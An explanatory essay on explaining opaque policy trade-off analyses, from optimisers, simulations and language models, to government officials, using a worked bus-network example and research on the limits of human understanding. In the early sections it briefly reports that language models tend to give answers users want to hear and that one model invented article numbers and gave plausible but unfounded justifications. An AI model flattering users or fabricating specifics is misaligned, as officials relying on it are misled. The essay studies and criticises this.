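# Explaining Opaque AI Trade-off Analyses to Government Officials

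## What officials are given and why they cannot check it

A trade-off analysis compares policy options on several measured objectives, such as lowering cost or emissions or raising employment, when no single option is best on all of them. Governments have long made these comparisons with tables and spreadsheets. Increasingly, they use computer programs that search thousands of options at a time. They also use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write up a policy choice in finished prose. The officials who use the results to make decisions usually cannot check them, and someone else, most often an adviser, has to explain the analysis.

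A small case shows the parts. Suppose that a city must choose between three plans for its bus network, and that its planners expect the following (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Cost a year | Average journey | Carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent diesel buses | €40 million | 31 minutes | 9,000 tonnes |
| Electric buses, present timetable | €52 million | 34 minutes | 3,000 tonnes |
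| Longer diesel routes | €44 million | 36 minutes | 9,500 tonnes |

The city can rule out the longer diesel routes because frequent diesel buses cost less, get people there sooner and emit less. The other two plans are non-dominated, because no rival does at least as well as either of them on every objective and better on at least one. Analysts call the scores of all the non-dominated options, taken together, the Pareto front, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The city can find the front by arithmetic, but it cannot choose between the plans on it that way. Choosing the electric buses over the frequent diesel buses would cost an extra €12 million a year and add three minutes to the average journey, in return for 6,000 fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is €2,000 a tonne, not counting the passengers' time, and whether it is worth paying is a political question.

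A councillor can do all of this on paper, but real analyses are often high-dimensional, meaning they have more objectives, inputs or uncertain conditions than a person can consider together. Dropping the dominated options also helps less as the number of objectives grows. If scores were random and independent, the chance that one of two options dominates the other would be 1 in 4 with three objectives and 1 in 512 with ten. Real scores are not random, but the tendency is much the same, and with enough objectives almost no options can be dropped.

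### Programs that search and programs that write

Simulation and optimisation programs do the large numerical searches. A simulation calculates how one plan would turn out under a set of assumptions, such as fuel prices or population growth. An optimiser generates plans, scores each one using the simulation, keeps the better ones, alters them and tries again, often for thousands of rounds. The official sees only the final result, perhaps a chart of the surviving options or a single recommended one.

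People wrote the equations in these simulations, so an expert can in principle read them. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) uses this difference to distinguish symbolic systems from learned models. Symbolic systems run on "if this, then that" rules, which experts can verify. Learned models, such as neural networks, contain only statistical relations picked up from data, so experts can examine them only afterwards, by their results. Most simulations have readable rules, but the distinction is becoming less clear. Germany's migration office uses AI models to assess migration movements, according to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, and such a forecast could easily become an input to an otherwise readable simulation. Even when experts can read all the equations, the result can be hard to explain, because why one plan out of ten thousand came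 out ahead of its neighbour may depend on every equation, every assumption about the future and when the search stopped.

An official can read every word of a language model's analysis but cannot tell from the text what the recommendation is based on. The model generates text that is statistically likely given the writing it was trained on. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that how plausible such text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is, that the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, and that models tend to produce answers that users want to hear. There may also be no table of scores behind the prose. A memo in favour of the electric buses may rest on a price for carbon, an oversight about journey times or the slant of the question, and it will read equally well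 in each case.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models for the most likely official justification of each of 15 Romanian legislative changes, repeating each request five times. Another language model graded the resulting 450 texts against the real explanatory memoranda. The three best models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness. They did well where a bill followed a standard template, such as the adoption of a European Union directive, but gave plausible but unfounded reasons for bills with an unusual political history, which should worry anyone who relies on such memos. One of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, tended to find the right types of argument but get the specifics wrong, including by inventing article numbers. The scores will soon be out of date because newer models have already overtaken all six, and they also rest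 on a small sample and an automated grader that can miss errors. The politician's problem will last longer. A politician can judge a human adviser by track record, affiliations and known commitments but, as Lucau and Voicu note, cannot inspect the training data and procedures that shaped a model's answers.

### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

An analysis is opaque to someone who relies on it but cannot follow or check its steps. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the reader's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate. The distinction matters because removing one source does not remove the others. Burrell studied systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores, but the distinction also applies to policy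 analysis. In a simulation, the scale comes from the number of runs and interacting equations, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to deal with. Some American judges receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and de Bruijn and colleagues note that the company behind the tool keeps its algorithm closed to the public. Publishing the algorithm would end the secrecy but would not make the score intelligible. The Swiss government built its internal chatbot, GovGPT, on an open model from Meta, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Meta lets outsiders download models of this family, and the smallest one that Lucau and Voicu tested has eight billion parameters, the numbers set during training. An official could inspect every parameter and be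 no closer to knowing why a summary left out an inconvenient paragraph.

A decent course in modelling helps with a different problem, since it teaches an official to read an equation, ask where an assumption came from and notice a missing cost. De Bruijn and colleagues list lack of expertise first among the obstacles to explanation. They warn that a simplified account for lay readers departs from how the system reached its result, and that opponents can contest the simplification. They add that the data often pass through a chain of algorithms from different sources, so expertise in one algorithm is not enough to understand the whole chain.

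A large analysis can produce too many scores for anyone to read, whatever their training. If the bus study grew to 10,000 plans, 12 objectives and 500 possible futures, it would produce 60 million scores. Either the mayor or the program's author would need almost two years to read them all at one per second without sleep.

Written conclusions can also be hard to check. In Ascher's example, an agency lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits the holding of one case, but would find it much harder to check that the rule fits all relevant precedent. Ascher infers that agencies should not use a model's output where checking it takes as much effort as doing the work from scratch. That seems right for legal research, but applied strictly, Ascher's standard would forbid most large optimisations, which nobody could have done by hand. For these, an official can instead have a partial explanation,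 a true but incomplete account of why the analysis gave its result, together with other people's tests of the parts the account leaves out.

### Who needs an explanation, and of what

What a partial explanation should include depends on who will read it. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations to identify who uses explanations and for what. It covers the administration of policy, such as deciding which homes to inspect for lead, rather than its design. All but one of the groups it identifies have close counterparts in a choice between whole policies. The exception is caseworkers who act on a prediction about a single person.

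The official making the decision has to judge whether to rely on the analysis, and needs it explained in the terms of their field. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate this with a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. A police chief would understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of the arrest code". An equivalent explanation of a trade-off analysis would tell the official what each option gives up and which assumptions would change the choice if they were wrong.

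An analyst needs explanations to find a model's mistakes. The standard example, which the same article retells, is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The model had no information about the more intensive care that hospitals routinely gave those patients. Whoever has to repair the model needs this kind of detail, but it distracts almost everyone else.

Amarasinghe and colleagues put auditors in the same group as senior decision-makers. Separating them is better for trade-off analyses, because an auditor may have to conclude that the decision-maker was misled. An auditor independently examines the data, code, assumptions and results, and so needs all of them in full, with version numbers. If a language model did the work, the auditor also needs the prompts, which are the instructions typed into it.

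Citizens affected by a decision need the reasons for it in plain language and a way to dispute it. When the decision concerns one person, an explanation can also identify changes that person could make, such as paying off a debt. A passenger who loses a bus stop has no such remedy, but can challenge the passenger count or the low weight the plan gave to journeys like hers. Explanation does not remove objections to the aim or the method. De Bruijn and colleagues describe a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that the public contested because it could bring anyone under suspicion, even though the authorities could partly explain how it worked.

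### What officials use now

Public evidence about officials' use of these tools is patchy, and far more of it concerns chatbots than optimisers. The best-documented case is that of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in December 2025 that he used chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, often for one or two hours a day. AlgorithmWatch reports that he speaks his unsorted thoughts into the program, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts under freedom-of-information law, and the ministry replied in February 2026 that the minister had so far used no AI chatbots in his capacity as digital minister.

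Both statements can be true if the daily hour or two counts as private use, and opposition members of parliament say he described it that way. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a minister's thinking could fall outside his function as minister, and that seems the better view. By June 2026 the ministry's account had changed. After *Die Zeit* reported, relying on detection software of uncertain accuracy, that AI had largely written several of his speeches and articles, a spokesman confirmed that the minister used AI as a working tool, including to structure ideas, according to Bernama's *German Digital Minister Faces Scrutiny for Use of AI in Official Texts* (2026). Opposition members then asked whether he had used chatbots on official business. The federal government's answer of 31 July (Bundesregierung, 2026) referred them to its replies to other questions, which describe prompts as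 interim results of internal work and give no model, prompt or number of hours.

Redbox, a chatbot the British government developed for its own staff, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025 and handled 30,000 messages a week, or about five per user. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. AlgorithmWatch, which gives this history, also reports that outsiders know little about what officials ask these tools. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including a request for the definition of digital inclusion, but the government rejected later, broader information requests as "vexatious". The wording of prompts matters because AlgorithmWatch's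 own small tests suggest that it can sometimes reverse a model's policy advice.

The most dramatic allegation, still unproven, is that the Trump administration used a chatbot to help set the tariffs it announced in April 2025, which fell heavily on some very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch itself calls the link "admittedly unprovable". The formula essentially divides a country's trade surplus with the United States by its exports there and halves the result, which is simple enough that an official in a hurry could have arrived at it without help.

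Evidence on American rulemaking is firmer. ProPublica reported in January 2026, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The sample document it produced appeared to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", although agencies use the preamble to give the reasons the law requires. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel said at a later meeting, according to notes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. It is uncertain how far the practice extends. Four senior technology officials knew of no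 such plan at other agencies, though Ascher lists a Treasury tool that picks out regulations for repeal and drafts the documents.

Outsiders have little chance of finding out which rules a model helped to write. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling observes that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can go undetected. There may also be no file to request, because National Archives guidance exempts staff who use AI for "personal convenience" from the rules on keeping records, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). The exemption raises the same question as Wildberger's private hours, which is where convenience ends and work begins. In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts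 Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue that agencies that create no records of their dealings with AI in effect shield their decisions from oversight.

That leaves the agencies' own staff to do the checking. Ascher proposes that an agency produce only as much AI text as its staff can review. According to ProPublica, the Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, between Trump's return to office and January. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said in October that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

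## Deciding what the official must understand

More reviewers would let an agency read more of its documents, but they would not change how much one official can take in. An adviser therefore has to decide early which parts of an analysis the official must understand. Experiments on human reasoning give some idea of how much a person can take in.

### Four variables at a time

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statements like this to test how many interacting variables people can reason about. Thirty academics and graduate students, all experienced with this type of data, completed unfinished descriptions of invented results shown in bar charts. The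 researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text as even as they could, so that a four-way problem was harder than two three-way problems only because participants had to consider all its variables together. Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way problems. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that participants working on four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

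The limit applies to variables that a person has to consider jointly. An official can still use a table with twelve objectives if they simply add up, because the official can consider them one at a time. Interactions are harder to follow. For example, electric buses might save more money when diesel is expensive, with a bigger difference on busy routes than on quiet ones, and a bigger gap between the routes in mild winters. That sentence has four variables, and most people will have to read it twice. Halford's participants were specialists reading about everyday topics, so the practical limit for a busy minister may well be lower.

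*Planning Following Stroke*, which uses Halford's method of measuring complexity, describes two ways round the limit. People can split a task into parts and do them in succession, or they can merge several variables into one, as a speedometer merges distance and time. But the needle alone does not show how speed depends on either. The €2,000 a tonne in the bus example is also a merged variable. It would be the same if the electric buses cost €2 million more and saved 1,000 tonnes, but a council short of money would see that choice very differently from the one in the original example.

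Halford worried most about what people do when a problem overloads them. They may stop, or they may slip into a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and decide wrongly. An adviser who simplifies the problem openly at least lets the official know what is missing.

### The feeling of understanding

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood something. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, mostly with familiar devices. As Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, including zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. The ratings dropped by about half a standard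 deviation in two of the studies. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers also found it in people's understanding of the consequences of policy proposals.

High office seems to make little difference to this illusion. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people that either varied participants' power or measured how powerful they felt. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. Education doesn't prevent it either. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field. In their earlier work, the illusion was stronger for topics that people feel they ought to know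 about, which would put ministers at particular risk in their own policy areas. They did not find that effect again in their 2024 experiment with 255 students.

Having experts nearby may contribute to an official's illusion of understanding. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people rated their own understanding of an unfamiliar natural phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it, although nobody had explained it to them. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. A minister with a modelling team down the corridor is in much the same position as the people who could have had access to the explanation. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI answers could contribute to the illusion in the same way because they are so easy to get.

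In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using an AI system that came with explanations. The system used seven facts about each borrower to predict whether they would default. A spreadsheet showed by how many percentage points each fact had raised or lowered a borrower's predicted risk from the average of 32 per cent. (Researchers call these contributions Shapley values.) Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 online. They explored the spreadsheet, described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked, tried to predict its output in eight cases, and then saw how well they had done. After each step they rated their understanding out of seven.

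The online group had also rated its understanding before seeing any explanations, at 4.33 on average. That rose to 4.75 after the explanations and fell to 3.64 after the test results. In the online group, 72 per cent of people rated themselves lower after seeing their results than after seeing the explanations, as did 63 per cent of the moderated group. The lower ratings were justified, since the online and moderated groups averaged 2.66 and 2.85 correct answers out of eight, respectively, and guessing would have averaged 1.86. Writing the description lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent nearly 11 minutes on it, compared with less than seven online. It seems that people have to work at an explanation, or see their own mistakes, before they notice that they understand less than they thought.

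An official's claim to understand an analysis is weak evidence that they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations raised perceived understanding and trust among 128 people, but these were self-ratings, and ratings of this kind fell when Chromik and colleagues tested people's understanding. An adviser learns more by changing the case and asking, for example, "If electricity cost twice as much, would the advice still hold?" Asking the official to explain something unrelated may also help, because Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing shows people they understand other things less well than they thought.

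The lending experiment was a demanding test, though. Participants had at most ten minutes with the explanations and no money at stake, and they had to predict the model's output for borrowers of every kind. Probably no short explanation could have prepared them for that.

### What a short account can settle

Suppose the bus study rests on 20 yes-or-no assumptions, such as whether diesel prices will rise or whether the depot will get its new grid connection on time. It recommends either electric or diesel buses for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers, so the planners could have produced 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ different analyses. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, which a computer can store in 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different pages. On average, each page would have to summarize at least 2¹⁰²⁴⁵⁷⁶ different analyses, so someone who has read only the page cannot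 know what the analysis would recommend in every case.

Real analyses are less arbitrary than this. If a study's only finding were "choose electric buses when a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth more than €2,000", that one line would determine every answer. A page can also determine every result by naming the program, its version and its data, but the reader would have to run the program to learn any of them. The argument applies when no short rule produces the results and the reader cannot run the program, which is probably true of most large simulations.

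The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a harsher conclusion. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin thinks explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that nobody should use such models where the stakes are high. Rudin is right about any explanation that an adviser offers as a substitute for the whole model, unless the model is simple enough not to need one. But a partial explanation can be true, such as the statement that the electric buses cost €12 million a year more, even if it leaves out a lot.

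A decision often depends on a few such facts. Say the city values a tonne of carbon dioxide at €2,500. The 6,000 tonnes are then worth €15 million a year, so the electric plan comes out €3 million ahead, ignoring passengers' time. The advice reverses if that plan costs more than €55 million a year, rather than the expected €52 million. A mayor who knows this can watch the price of batteries and know when to reconsider. A vast number of different analyses would have given her the same threshold, and it does not matter for this decision which one she has.

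However, somebody has to find the right facts. A cold winter alone might not change the advice, and neither might a late grid connection, but the two together could reverse it. An adviser who varied one assumption at a time would miss this, and could then mislead the mayor even though every sentence of the explanation was true. Twenty assumptions make 190 pairs and 1,140 trios. A computer can test them all, and the mayor can understand the results, but she has to trust somebody else about how thorough the search was.

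### Can a partly false model give understanding?

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to all of us, which would include the modeller as well as the minister, because no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand so many fast computations.

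Beisbart (2021) finds the definition too narrow, arguing that there is more to the opacity of simulations than having too many steps to check by hand. Beisbart defines a method's opacity as its disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. This definition suits an adviser better because resistance can be stronger or weaker, so an explanation may reduce the opacity of an analysis even though nobody can remove it.

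Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik ask a different question, whether understanding has to consist of truths. Elgin thinks it doesn't, and writes of "felicitous falsehoods". In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik uses the ideal gas law, which assumes that a gas consists of points that exert no force on one another. No real gas is like this, yet the law explains the volume of a gas in a balloon, and scientists still use it where they could use more accurate equations. Potochnik concludes that the assumption helps because it is false, since it removes detail that would hide the pattern. Researchers also look for different patterns in the same phenomenon, so no single simplification is best for all of them. Opponents, including Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa in joint work, answer that the falsehoods are merely convenient. Potochnik accepts that an explanation needs some accuracy, and says the law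 itself should be approximately true of the gases it describes.

Humphreys and Potochnik can both be right, because he denies that anyone can know every step of a computation, while she holds that people can understand a phenomenon through a partly false model. A minister might understand why frequent buses attract passengers without knowing why a program ranked one timetable above ten thousand others. The adviser should say whether an explanation covers the phenomenon or the computation, because it is easy to explain only the phenomenon and leave the minister believing that she also understands the computation.

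The comparison with the gas law also makes an adviser's simple account look better than it may be. Scientists know a good deal about when real gases depart from the law, but an adviser can rely on a simple account in the same way only after measuring where it departs from the analysis. Scientists also choose simplifications to suit their own questions, whereas an official receives one that somebody else chose. An adviser might leave out a three-minute increase in the average journey because it looks small beside the change in carbon emissions, even though a mayor who won office by promising faster buses needs that fact most.

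### Five questions for the decider

An official who cannot follow the whole analysis can still decide responsibly if they have answers to five questions. A partial explanation can answer some of these questions much better than others.

| What the official needs to know | An answer in the bus case | Can a partial explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the choice give up, and for what? | €12 million a year and three minutes a journey, for 6,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide | Yes, for the objectives that the analysts measured |
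| Whose values set the weights? | The council chose €2,500 a tonne | It can give the weights and their origin, but not settle whether they are right |
| What would reverse the advice? | Electric buses costing more than €55 million a year | Only for changes that somebody tested |
| How sure is the result? | Electric buses came out ahead in 460 of 500 simulated futures | In part, because the model itself may be wrong |
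| Who has checked it? | An outside team reran the model with its own passenger forecast | No, the official needs the checker's own report |

The first answer is the easiest to give and to mistake for a complete one. The bus table doesn't include noise, and a resident of a street with 300 diesel buses a day would want to know why.

Weights are harder, because politicians often have reasons to leave them unsettled. Diane Coyle, in the Brookings commentary *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, says that an algorithm needs a precise objective, while a political compromise may work only because nobody has spelled one out. Her main example is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. It gave most weight to reproducing each school's past results, so it marked down strong pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It exempted small classes,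 which helped private schools. The algorithm was meant to prevent grade inflation, but the government had not said so publicly beforehand, and it dropped the results after days of uproar. Officials would have needed to know before the results came out that preventing inflation school by school conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, and that they would have to choose between the two themselves, because an explanation of how the algorithm worked could not settle the question.

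Coyle thinks that making objectives explicit would be uncomfortable and might break useful compromises, which is a fair warning about automatic decisions. A trade-off analysis can avoid some of this difficulty by presenting several non-dominated plans, so that members of a coalition can agree on a bus plan without agreeing on the value of a tonne of carbon. But if the analysts have already applied weights to reach a single recommendation, the official should know who chose the weights, because that choice is political.

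How an adviser words the point of reversal may matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ways of explaining an AI's numerical predictions. One group of participants got no explanation, and another got scores for the importance of each input. The others got counterfactual explanations, which describe how different inputs would have changed the output, either as single values or as ranges. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved both participants' understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it. A prediction is simpler than a policy choice, but the finding suggests telling the mayor that the advice holds as long as the electric plan costs less than €55 million, rather than that it would have been different at €58 million.

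Electric buses came out ahead in 460 of the 500 simulated futures. An official could easily read this as a 92 per cent chance that the advice is right, but all 500 futures use the same equations. If those equations overstate a bus's battery range in January, the error affects every run. The spread of results that the analysts report therefore can't show whether the equations are sound. To find out, the official needs somebody to check them against real buses or a model built by other people.

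The question about checking therefore needs an answer from outside. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) warns that plausible explanations could mislead users about how well a system works. An adviser who gives a good explanation of an unchecked analysis may leave the official worse off, because the official becomes more confident in the analysis without having better grounds to trust it.

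### Ministers and their economists

An obvious objection is that ministers have always relied on economists and modellers whose work they could not audit, and governments carried on, so it is unclear why an analysis made with AI should have to meet a higher standard.

Much of the objection is sound. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reviews how coarse and incomplete lay explanations are, and adds that scientists may not be so different. In Keil's account, science works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. A minister using a Treasury forecast has always needed to know which official stood behind it, how earlier forecasts had turned out and who disagreed, but not how to rebuild it. That information is just as useful when a program produces the forecast. The Royal Society makes the related point that people have built safeguards and audits around human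 decisions over a long time. Officials can extend many of these to computed advice.

Relying on AI does differ in some ways from relying on economists. Humphreys grants that computing resembles the division of labour in science, where no one person understands the whole of a large project, but says that the opacity has a very different source. Somebody can normally explain each part of a divided project, whereas a long computation has stretches that nobody can go through. This matters less than it may seem for the comparison with economists, because finance ministries were running computer models of the economy long before chatbots existed. Language models are a bigger change. A minister can ask the economist who wrote a memo what she assumed. A language model will answer the same question fluently, but its answer is new text and need not describe whatever produced the memo.

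A shared model can also spread one error to many advisers. Suppose that five economists are each wrong one time in five, independently of one another. A majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and all five only once in 3,125 times. If all five take their answer from one model that is wrong one time in five, they will all be wrong one time in five, and the minister will see five experts agree. The real difference is smaller, because economists who read the same textbooks and use the same statistics also share mistakes. But a model that a whole government uses can put the same mistake into the ministry's advice, the auditor's review and the opposition's reply, and British departments have already moved from their own chatbot to a handful of commercial ones. An official who hears that a second team has confirmed the result should ask which model that team used.

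## Cutting many options down to a few

Somebody has usually decided which options the official will see before a second team checks the result. A search program can produce thousands of plans, but a minister may have time to consider only five. Removing dominated plans is the obvious first step, but it often leaves far too many.

### How many options survive

Suppose a program has scored 1,000 options, and the scores are random, with no ties and no connection between objectives. On average, about 7 options will be non-dominated with two objectives, 29 with three, 76 with four, 157 with five and 765 with ten.

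These figures come from a formula in Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*. If E(n, d) is the expected number of non-dominated options among n options with d objectives, then

E(n, d) = E(1, d−1)/1 + E(2, d−1)/2 + … + E(n, d−1)/n, where E(n, 1) = 1.

Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti explain in *Skyline Queries, Front and Back* why a formula of this kind works. If options are added to a list one at a time, from the cheapest to the most expensive, the k-th option costs more than everything already on the list. It therefore survives only if it is non-dominated among those k options on the remaining objectives. On average, E(k, d−1) of the k options are non-dominated on those objectives, and the k-th is as likely as any other to be one of them, so its chance of surviving is E(k, d−1)/k. Adding up these chances gives the average number of options that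 survive. With two objectives, the k-th option has to be the best so far on the second, which has a chance of 1/k, so the total for 1,000 options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, which comes to 7.49.

Real objectives are connected. If cheap plans also tend to be clean and quick, a few plans that do well on every objective dominate most of the others, and the list shrinks. If cheap plans tend to be slow or dirty, the list grows. Shang and Kitsuregawa, in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, think such conflict is more common, as with hotels, where a good location costs more. Even in the mildest version of their model, which rules out only the options that do too well overall, about 55 of 1,000 options survive with two objectives and 242 with three. In the most severe version, every gain on one objective brings an equal loss elsewhere, and all 1,000 survive.

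Rounding shortens the list, because many options stay on it only through tiny differences. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses an invented food-delivery problem in which four of the plans cost between €5,000.00 and €5,000.50 and take 49, 45, 40 and 39 minutes. All four are non-dominated, since each slower plan saves a few cents. If the analysts round costs to the nearest ten euros, only the 39-minute plan remains. Few people would object to that, but someone still has to decide how large a cost difference to ignore.

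### Weights, minimums and merged objectives

This example uses four invented options to show what happens when analysts cut the list further. Scores are out of 100 and higher is always better, so a 90 on cost means the option is cheap.

| Option | Cost | Jobs | Emissions | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 90 | 70 |

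No option dominates another. If an analyst follows the seemingly neutral rule of keeping the best option on each objective, A stays for cost, B for jobs, and D for both emissions and fairness. This drops C, the only option with no score below 60, and an official who sees only the other three will conclude that every plan involves a serious sacrifice.

The most common method is the weighted sum, in which the analyst multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, C and D tie at 60, ahead of B at 57.5 and A at 52.5. If the forecasts stay the same but cost gets half the weight and the other objectives share the rest equally, A comes first with 65 and D falls from joint first to last, with 50.

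The effect of weights also depends on how each objective is scaled. The user in Ceyhan's example asks for an equal balance between cost and delivery time. The program rescales both so that the best available figure counts as 0 and the worst as 1, gives each half the weight, and picks a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. The slowest plan on the list takes 50 minutes and is dominated, because another costs the same and takes 49. If an analyst deleted that dominated plan beforehand, the time scale would change and the program would pick a different plan, at €14,000 and 35 minutes.

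Some good compromises cannot win under any weights. If C had scored 54 on everything instead of 60, it would still be non-dominated and the only option with no score below 50. But for every set of weights, at least one of A, B and D would beat it, so an analyst who tried thousands of weightings and kept all the winners would never find it.

The choice of weights matters as much in a study of actual policy proposals. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used an optimiser to assemble packages of measures against three harms from AI-generated media, one of them political manipulation. Packages scored well if they reduced harm and had public support, and lost points for cost. The harm estimates are soft because they came from language models, which rewrote short stories as if the measures were in force and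 then rated the results. The best packages contained one or two measures when the weights were equal, and between seven and fifteen when all the weight was on harm. Repeated runs with the same weights often found different packages with similar scores, so chance could determine which package reached a minister.

A minimum threshold is easier to explain than a weight. If every score must be at least 50, only C remains. A minimum of 40 also keeps B, and a minimum of 61 rules out every option. Thresholds suit legal limits and physical impossibilities, where there is a real cutoff. Elsewhere, they can eliminate an option over a trivial difference. For example, a minimum of 41 would remove B because its fairness score is one point too low.

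Whether a measure is feasible can be a matter of opinion. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding legally or technically infeasible measures rather than giving them a high cost, which seems sensible. In their study, they served as the expert panel themselves, and one member's vote was enough to mark a measure infeasible. For political manipulation, the panel's votes removed nine of 31 measures, which cut the number of possible packages from about 2.1 billion to 4.2 million. One of the nine was to have social media companies label AI-generated posts. The panel ruled it out on the ground that nobody can reliably identify all such content, but a legislator might think labeling some of it is better than labeling none.

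Analysts can also drop objectives or merge them. Going from five objectives to four would cut the 157 random survivors to 76. This is harmless if two objectives rank the options in the same order, as litres of diesel and tonnes of carbon dioxide would in a choice between diesel timetables. In the table, an analyst could drop either emissions or fairness without making any option dominated, but without jobs, C dominates B. The same happens if the analyst averages jobs and fairness into one "social" score, because B, C and D then all score 60, and C is cheaper than B and equal on everything else. Either change may look like a minor simplification, but it removes the best plan for employment. To catch such losses, analysts can run the comparison with and without the change and list every option that disappears.

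### Choosing a representative few

Analysts who prefer not to set weights can look for a small set of options that represents the rest. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three ways to define such a set. All three start from the distance between options, which is the sum of the differences in their scores. A and D, for example, differ by 60, 10, 60 and 20, so they are 150 apart.

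Uniformity keeps options that are as different from each other as possible. Coverage keeps options so that every option left out is as close as possible to one that was kept. Boehmer and Wittmann's own measure, directed coverage, works like coverage but counts only the objectives on which the omitted option is better than the kept one, since an official loses nothing where the kept option is better. If the analyst may keep two of the four options, uniformity selects A and D, coverage selects A and C, and directed coverage selects C and D, so B is left out each time.

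Boehmer and Wittmann then tested the measures against five formal requirements, or axioms. No measure meets more than two.

| Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept option stays if it improves | No | No | Yes |
| Two nearly identical options never both get a place | Yes | No | No |
| A kept option that is the most extreme on some objective stays if it becomes more so | Yes | No | No |
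| An option with a clear overall lead gets a place | No | No | Yes |
| An option far from all the others gets a place | No | Yes | No |

Selecting for uniformity can even drop an option because it has improved. Suppose a minister asks for a cheaper version of D, and engineers raise its cost score from 30 to 65. The distance between A and D falls from 150 to 115, which is less than the 120 between A and B. Selecting for uniformity now gives A and B, so D is left out of the minister's next briefing.

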